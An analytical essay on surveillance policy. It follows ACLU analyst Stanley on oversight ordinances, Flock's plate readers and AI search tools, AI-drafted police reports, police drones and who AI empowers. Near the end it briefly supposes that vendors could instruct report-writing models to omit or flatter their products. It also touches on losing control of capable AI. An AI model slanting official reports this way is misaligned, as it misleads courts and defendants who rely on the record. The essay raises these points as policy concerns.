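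Even an approved policy may not be enough to restrain surveillance. San Francisco's police had an approved policy for license plate readers, but in September 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accused them of violating state law by giving agencies outside California direct access to the database. In San Diego, the council weakened its surveillance ordinance before final passage. Wray (2022) reports in *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval* that the council exempted officers on federal task forces after the police chief said that federal agencies forbid them to disclose what technology they use.

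New Orleans allowed limited use of face recognition in investigations but banned it as a "surveillance tool". In 2025 the Washington Post revealed that officers had been getting help for two years from Project NOLA, a private group whose cameras can raise an alert when they recognize someone on a watch list. The police said they had paused the arrangement. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, cites e-mails in which officers were still sending the group photographs of suspects in November 2025. The department dismissed a complaint, saying such requests were not a "use" of the technology. Stanley plausibly infers that the practice continued into 2026, but the e-mails stop in November. His rule against borrowing private systems covers this case, but someone outside the police would need to enforce it.

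### Too slow, and blind to risk

Police and city officials complain that the approval process for surveillance technology wastes effort. San Francisco gave the committee that runs its surveillance ordinance no extra money, and the committee could spare only one employee. Seattle's policy file on license plate readers for police patrols ran to 353 pages. In San Francisco, a device that anonymously counts people entering a park goes through the same procedure as a drone capable of face recognition. The city's district attorney and sheriff exempted 48 technologies between them, arguing that disclosure would help criminals avoid detection. In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened the rules for police, allowing them to try a new tool for a year before submitting a policy.

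The San Francisco Controller's Office agreed about the waste but disagreed with the exemptions, which free some of the riskiest tools from review. It suggested keeping sensitive details confidential instead. It also recommended considering San Jose's approach, in which a privacy office approves low-risk uses and sends only high-risk ones to the council.

Sorting tools by risk makes sense for the people counter, but then the dispute is over who does the sorting. Atlanta's council expects to vote on December 7, 2026, on a three-tier ordinance that puts plate readers in the middle tier, which requires an impact report but no public hearing or council vote. The ACLU of Georgia wants a hearing and a vote for every contract above $20,000. San Jose's privacy office checked the access logs and reported that police had followed their plate-reader policy in 2023. Two years later, according to the ACLU's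 *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*, the ACLU and EFF sued the city over the same readers. The lawsuit doesn't contradict the privacy office's finding, because police can follow a policy that permits too much.

### Does oversight legitimize surveillance?

Some officials like the process. The police chief of Davis, California, had no real issues with it and said the council had approved most of what the police asked for. Abolitionists, who want to take surveillance tools away from the police altogether, could cite the chief's remark as evidence for their position.

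Southerland describes the critics' argument that a law like CCOPS gives the police a series of steps to complete, after which they can tell anyone who objects that the community has already reviewed the technology. On this view, residents spend time feeding a surveillance bureaucracy when they could be working to dismantle the surveillance. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group, and its partner Free Radicals argued in 2020 that transparency, training and oversight do not change the underlying system. The hearings also may not reach the people under most surveillance. In Seattle, an average of nine members of the public commented on each technology, and the city admitted that its outreach to the most affected communities had failed.

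Southerland accepts much of this but would still use the laws to move step by step toward abolition. Seattle's ordinance revealed that the city's transportation department had a system that tracked people and cars through their Wi-Fi signals without the public's knowledge. When a Seattle detective used the face-recognition service Clearview AI without approval, the violation helped campaigners win a countywide ban on government use of face recognition. But Southerland concedes that, apart from outright bans, there is little evidence that these laws have been central to stopping any police technology.

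The ACLU counted more than 55 localities that ended contracts with Flock in the year to June 2026. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) gives a later count, by the advocacy group Secure Justice, of 214 cities and counties since 2021, including 90 in August 2026. Only 26 jurisdictions have CCOPS laws, so at least 188 of the 214 acted without one. Open opposition achieved far more in one month than formal review had in years, as abolitionists would expect. But much of the anger began when reporters found immigration searches in the audit logs, so disclosure contributed to the cancellations. The counts also overstate the retreat from plate readers. Denver, for example, replaced Flock with its competitor Axon and cut its retention period from 30 days to 21.

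### From regulation to a ban

The ACLU has moved toward banning license plate readers. In 2015 its Minnesota affiliate supported regulating them as a "legitimate tool" for narrow purposes, according to the ACLU of Minnesota's *Legislative Data Practices Commission Testimony* (2025). The national organization published a model law to regulate them in February 2026. By May it was backing a federal amendment to restrict them to collecting tolls, in its *Letter to Congress in Support of Amendment to Ban Automatic License Plate Readers* (2026). In September Marlow told a Senate subcommittee that the best protection was to ban them altogether. Stanley had similarly called rejecting plate readers the most protective step in August, but he advised communities that keep them to write limits into law, because companies can change their own policies at any time.

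The ACLU still offers its model bills as a fallback, but its preference for a ban suggests that it has lost confidence in police and vendors to keep to the rules. If police complied, deleting data after three minutes would provide most of the privacy of a ban and still let them find stolen cars. But a ban is easier to check, because anyone can see that a camera is gone, while a driver can't see whether a server has deleted a record. Regular outside audits in New Hampshire could show whether police delete the data on time. If they do, the case for banning plate readers everywhere becomes much weaker.

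## How Stanley applies his principles to new AI tools

If police delete plate records within three minutes, software can't reveal much from them about how a driver lives. But police keep most of their data longer, and companies now sell them AI tools that search it, look for suspicious patterns and use it to draft official documents. Stanley has responded to these products mostly in short posts and papers. He wants limits or outside testing for some of them and wants police to reject others altogether.

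### Cameras that take instructions in plain words

Older video analytics could find only what developers had trained it to find. In Stanley's example, a developer shows a program millions of pictures of horses and elephants until it can tell them apart. A vision language model also draws on general knowledge from the text of the internet. It might therefore find a zebra without having been shown a picture of one, by using the knowledge that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. Stanley concluded in March 2025 that such models could recognize an enormous variety of objects and events, and that they seemed much better than older analytics at understanding a whole scene.

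Users can also describe what they want detected in plain language instead of choosing from a fixed menu. A homeowner can type "text me if the dog jumps on the couch", but Stanley points out that someone else can type "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". Companies had to build a detector for each thing the older systems looked for, so a city council could ask for the list. Now the operator can make up new categories, and a council approving a camera cannot know what the operator will use it to find. This makes it harder to check compliance with Stanley's 2019 rule that each deployment have a narrow purpose, because doing so would require a record of the operator's commands.

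Stanley's point that cameras can do harm both when they fail and when they work also applies to these models. The testing firm IPVM tried one company's new product and found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". If a system is right often enough that guards stop checking it, its remaining errors can lead to false accusations. If the errors disappear, operators can collect richer information and judge people in more places. Stanley calls for the guardrails set out in his 2019 report, and he expects that without them operators will use cameras to enforce nearly every law, regulation and employer's rule they can monitor.

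In that report, Stanley warned that progress might be extremely rapid or might "stall out completely". He noted that software still struggled to match the same pedestrian across cameras, and that a shortage of labeled video was holding the field back. He expected much of the improvement to come from work on self-driving cars. Progress did not stall, but the big step he described in 2025 came from language models.

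By 2026, searchable footage was an ordinary product. Flock advertises searches for a "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat", according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. A person must type a request to start these searches, whereas in 2019 Stanley mainly feared software that judges everyone in real time. The real-time uses he listed in 2025, such as gun detection and the monitoring of drivers and workplaces, are narrower than what he feared in 2019.

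Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) introduces a search tool that can find, for example, a "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". To guard against abusive commands, Flock promises a content moderation policy that keeps searches to "objective criteria". A filter based on this policy could block a search for a Black man, but it would have more trouble with searches for a political slogan on a T-shirt or bumper sticker, because the presence of a slogan is also an objective criterion.

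### Software that looks for suspicious drivers

In February 2025, Flock announced Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when "suspect vehicles" have appeared in several states. The company linked this pattern to trafficking and organized retail theft. Another feature, Convoy Search, finds vehicles that often appear together. In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, Stanley (2025) argued that these features changed the cameras' purpose from investigating suspicion to generating it.

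Stanley accepts that an officer on the street may react to something suspicious. He objects to police storing everyone's journeys and then having an algorithm choose whom to look at. He asked whether anybody knows of a driving pattern typical of criminals that would not match far more innocent people. If one driver in 10,000 were a trafficker, and the software flagged 90 percent of traffickers and only 1 percent of everyone else, then among a million drivers it would flag 90 traffickers and 9,999 innocent people. These figures are invented, but traffickers are so rare that most flagged drivers would be innocent even under quite different ones.

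Flock's announcement didn't make clear whether "suspect vehicles" were cars police already suspected or cars the software had picked out. Stanley assumed the latter, though he qualified it with "apparently". A newer product supports his concern more clearly. In August 2026, WIRED reporters reconstructed a Flock tool called OS Investigate from files exposed through the company's login pages. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* (2026), 14 of the ready-made prompts the reporters examined needed no plate, name or physical description. One prompt flagged vehicles that had visited three or more shops in three days. Another found people arrested more than twice in two years, mapped their homes and requested a detailed "workup" on three of them.

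Stanley wrote his 2019 recommendations for video, but they apply to license plate records with little adjustment. Recommendation 8 is that agencies should never use the software for "general public suspicion generation", and a search that starts without a suspect or a crime is a clear example. Recommendation 15 rules out suspicion of lawful behavior, which would include visiting three shops in three days. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 logs in which police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot, so the suspicion came from the police rather than an algorithm.

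Recommendation 14 requires that any flagging be transparent and non-discriminatory, and calls for a ban where designers cannot prevent arbitrary decisions. Stanley says the public knows nothing about Flock's algorithms or their error rates. A search based on past arrests would also tend to return people from neighborhoods where police already make many arrests.

Flock has a better defense against recommendation 13, which forbids autonomous decisions that could seriously affect someone's life, because its software produces a lead and an officer decides what to do with it. That protects a driver only if the officer is willing to doubt the lead. Kresak (2026), writing for the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports in *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate* that Alex Marthews of the civil-liberties group Restore The Fourth said police were not getting in-depth training in how to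 question such findings.

Flock told WIRED that OS Investigate was still in development with a small group of police partners, was separate from its plate-reader product and might change before release. It did not dispute the features. Flock Safety's *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026) defends the company more broadly, arguing that a plate reader cannot track anyone because it takes a picture at one moment on a short stretch of road. It adds that more than 30 courts have ruled in favor of such systems, and that only 19 of about 3,900 agencies (0.48 percent) ran searches that explicitly referred to protests.

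A dated series of pictures can track a car even though a single picture can't, and Flock sells tools that connect the pictures. The court rulings came before *Chatrie*, though that decision didn't settle the question of road cameras. The 0.48 percent covers only agencies whose officers mentioned a protest in the search log, where many officers write only "investigation". Even if the true share were just as small, it would measure misuse of searches that officers start. Stanley objects to software that proposes the suspects, and his objection would remain even if every officer followed the rules.

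Marlow and Stanley (2026) also argue, in *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils*, that Flock has lied to local officials. They cite an April 2026 exchange in which a Flock executive told the city council of Oshkosh, Wisconsin, that the system did not create a "pattern or heat map of an individual's movement". Even if OS Investigate is a separate product, a council voting on cameras would want to know that the company was building software to search the cameras' records for patterns of movement.

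In *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*, Stanley (2025) described Flock's plan to connect its records to commercial data brokers so that police could "jump from LPR [license plate recognition] to person". Its plate readers would also provide live video and 15-second clips. A new network would let businesses share hot lists, which reminded Stanley of the blacklists that employers once kept of union organizers. He asked communities to keep their police out of Flock's system and asked state and local governments to pass strong privacy laws.

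Public pressure has stopped one of Flock's expansions without a new law. In October 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warned that Flock's gunshot-detection microphones would start listening for human distress, which the company's advertising had at first described as "screaming". Guariglia (2026) reports in *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout Of Audio “Distress Detection” Of Human Voices* that Flock dropped the feature in July 2026, citing "careful consideration and community consultation". However, the microphones are still in place, and Flock could bring the feature back wherever no law forbids it.

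### Police reports that AI drafts

The Texas sheriff's office that searched Flock's network for a woman who had had an abortion also used AI to help write its report. According to 404 Media, the office used the software partly to summarize a discussion of "the legal implications of the situation". Flock cites the sheriff's statement that the office was checking on the woman's safety.

Draft One, from the police-technology company Axon, drafts police reports from body-camera recordings. It transcribes the audio of a recording the officer selects, then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a first-person account. The officer can edit the draft before swearing that it is true. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, asked departments not to let officers write reports this way.

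Some of his reasons concern quality. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black English and other dialects, and a language model can add false details. To check that officers read the draft, Axon makes them fill in blanks, and departments can also have the program insert absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel. Axon's chief executive admitted that most agencies didn't want the absurd sentences. By default, the software excluded incidents involving felonies or arrests, but Axon executives said agencies were rapidly turning off those restrictions.

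His argument about memory applies however good the draft is. An officer's recollection and a video are two separate pieces of evidence, and the officer may have noticed things the camera missed. But reading an account based on the recording can change what the officer remembers. An officer who searched someone illegally might also find a justification in background audio that nobody heard at the time. A better model makes both problems worse, because officers will have less reason to question a convincing draft.

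Stanley also relies on the work of the law professor Andrew Ferguson. Ferguson's *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* argues that having to write down the reasons for a stop or search reminds officers of the limits on their power. This resembles Stanley's argument about cameras, because in both cases tedious human work restrains the police and software removes the tedium.

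The remaining objection is secrecy, which conflicts with Stanley's 2019 rule on disclosure in legal cases. An Axon executive said the company deliberately does not store the original draft because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Without that draft, a defense lawyer can't tell which words came from the officer. Utah now requires a disclaimer on AI-assisted reports, according to the EFF, and California also requires police to keep an audit trail, the Kiowa County Press reports. Such laws can help the defense lawyer, but they don't restore the officer's independent memory.

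Stanley suggests that officers record a spoken account of the incident and have software transcribe and tidy it. This would spare them the typing, and the recording would preserve what they remembered.

Saving time is the main selling point of these products. The National Policing Institute says that early adopters report significant savings, but that two randomized studies did not find them. In a May 2026 post for the ACLU, Stanley quoted Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, summarizing the research.

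| Study | Who used AI | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues, 2024 | Police using Draft One | No saving |
| Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025 | Users of a different AI tool | 18.5 minutes more per incident |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Experienced programmers | 19% slower |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, 2026 | Clinicians who opted in | About 13 minutes saved per eight scheduled patient hours |

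Only the 2024 trial tested Draft One, and only in one department. The result for programmers is weak evidence about police reports, and all the findings could change with newer models. Still, Adams said no independent evaluation supported what vendors were telling police departments. Stanley suspects that users overestimate the time they save because fixing an AI draft is more interesting than writing from scratch.

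Adams also co-wrote the latest study, which tested report quality. In it, 92 officers with the rank of sergeant or above, who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports, rated 80 reports on clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and utility. Twenty of the reports had been drafted with Draft One, and the officers could identify these no better than chance. The AI-assisted reports showed no reliable improvement overall and scored lower on accuracy, falling from roughly the 50th percentile to the 36th.

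That is a problem for a product sold on quality, but the evidence of lower accuracy is fairly weak. The reviewers judged how accurate a report seemed, which may differ from how well it matched events. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 3.8 percent of the time (p = .038). But with five independent measures and no real differences, at least one would fall below the usual .05 threshold about 23 percent of the time. Researchers could settle the question by comparing reports with the footage and with what officers said before they saw a draft.

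Stanley (2026) added in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that vendors may care what the reports say. Vigilant Solutions, a plate-reader company, once used a training slideshow that recommended not mentioning plate readers in police reports where possible. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now also sells an AI report writer. Axon sells plate readers, drones and Tasers as well as its AI report writer, Draft One. Either company could instruct its model to leave out its other products or describe them favorably.

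Stanley doubts that any company is doing this yet; the argument is that companies have the motive and opportunity. An Axon executive has said the company turns off "all the creativity" so the model keeps to the facts. Outsiders could check by giving the software pairs of recordings that differ only in whether an officer mentions a Taser or a plate reader, then seeing whether the drafts omit the mention. They would need access to the product, which is another reason for Stanley's rule that police buy only what independent experts can test.

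### Drones for the police and for everyone else

In "drone as first responder" programs, police send a drone to an emergency call, often before officers arrive. Chula Vista, California, launched the first in 2018, according to Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*. Stanley's *Curbs Needed on Police Drone Surveillance of Public Gatherings* (2024) reported that an estimated 1,400 of the roughly 18,000 US police agencies flew drones by March 2024.

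San Francisco's police later accidentally streamed drone videos onto the open internet. Two security researchers captured 48 hours' worth and gave it to WIRED, which asked Stanley to comment. In a July 2026 post for the ACLU, he wrote that nobody in more than three hours of flight video looked up. He argued that people have generally been able to see whoever was watching them, but a quiet drone removes that protection. It can also follow a car across the city with little effort. Some videos showed people and furniture inside apartments.

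Many drone flights appeared to accomplish nothing. A drone would take off, fly around, zoom in on various things and return to its dock. In one video, a drone followed two men in a car, and police logged the reason as "Suspicious person in a vehicle". Stanley began to find the men's movements suspicious himself. Then the driver parked, took a basketball out of the trunk and headed to the courts with his passenger.

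Stanley asked for independent criminologists to observe whole operations, from the emergency call onwards, and publish the percentage of drone flights that were useful. *Police Magazine* had already rejected an ACLU call for a moratorium on new drone programs. Its editorial called the existing programs "a resounding success" that had likely saved lives. It also said that short battery life prevented the abuses the ACLU feared, though a short flight is long enough to film the inside of an apartment. The editorial praised the programs' transparency and singled out Chula Vista, which was sued in 2021 after it refused a journalist access to drone footage.

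The San Francisco videos can't show how useful the drones are, because they cover only 48 hours and include some training flights. As Stanley acknowledges, a flight that finds nothing may save an officer a trip. A department could measure the benefit by sending drones to a random half of suitable calls and comparing response times, injuries and officer hours. A council would still have to decide whether the benefit justified filming everyone below.

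Stanley defends drone use by journalists and the public. The Federal Aviation Administration has proposed letting certain facilities apply to restrict flights overhead. In *Flight Restrictions Threaten to Smother Drone Journalism*, Stanley (2026) accepts restrictions over places such as nuclear plants, but wants the agency to weigh the value of journalism and define the danger more precisely. He calls aerial photography "a form of power". His examples include an amateur in Texas who discovered pig's blood flowing from a slaughterhouse into a waterway, and a Reuters drone that filmed immigration detainees spelling out "SOS" with their bodies.

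In a March 2026 paper, Stanley argued that US policy was denying ordinary people access to the skies while granting it to government agencies and corporations. DroneXL (2026) quotes his complaint that the administration expects to watch the public but won't "allow the people to watch the government". He therefore objects to unequal power more than to drones themselves. That distinction works well when drones film a detention center or a slaughterhouse, but less well when they film someone at an apartment window, whose privacy a hobbyist can invade as easily as a police officer can. His post on drone journalism does not address that case.

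### Who will AI empower?

Stanley applies the same test to AI in general. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) starts from George Orwell's argument that tanks favor despotism because they are expensive and hard to make, while muskets and rifles are "inherently democratic". When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Stanley thought language models were like tanks. By August 2025 he was less sure, because more companies could build language models, open-source models were improving and smaller models could do useful work on local computers.

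Stanley thought it more important to ask whom AI would empower than whether the United States or China would win the AI race, whether AI would reach human-level general intelligence, or when it would start to carry out tasks for people. He found some of those questions interesting but wrote that they were getting too much attention. In his worst case, a handful of companies control the models that everyone uses. They could filter what people learn, refuse service to those they dislike and monitor everyone's queries. This could happen even if the technology stopped improving. To judge which way things are going, he would watch how much it costs to train a model, whether people can run good models on their own machines, and how healthy open-source research is.

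Much of the debate about AI risk is about whether developers can control very capable systems. Stanley asks what the people who control them will do with them. Solving the control problem could make this one worse, because a perfectly obedient model gives more power to whoever directs it. In 2019 he similarly imagined AI guards that follow instructions "to the letter". But he dismisses "speculative musings about AGI" without arguing that loss of control is unlikely, and if it happened, who owned the system might matter very little. He does say that rapid progress, which has since occurred, would make the distribution of power matter more.

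Stanley's preference for local, open models also conflicts with some of the limits he wants on surveillance. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that police officers want AI they can run without data leaving the premises. That would keep sensitive files away from AI companies. But a department running its own model could also remove any filter on what its cameras look for, and no outside company would have a record of its commands. Stanley recognized part of this problem in March 2025, when he welcomed the spread of AI beyond a few large companies but wrote that guardrails would become vital as "various parties, well-intentioned and not" used it.
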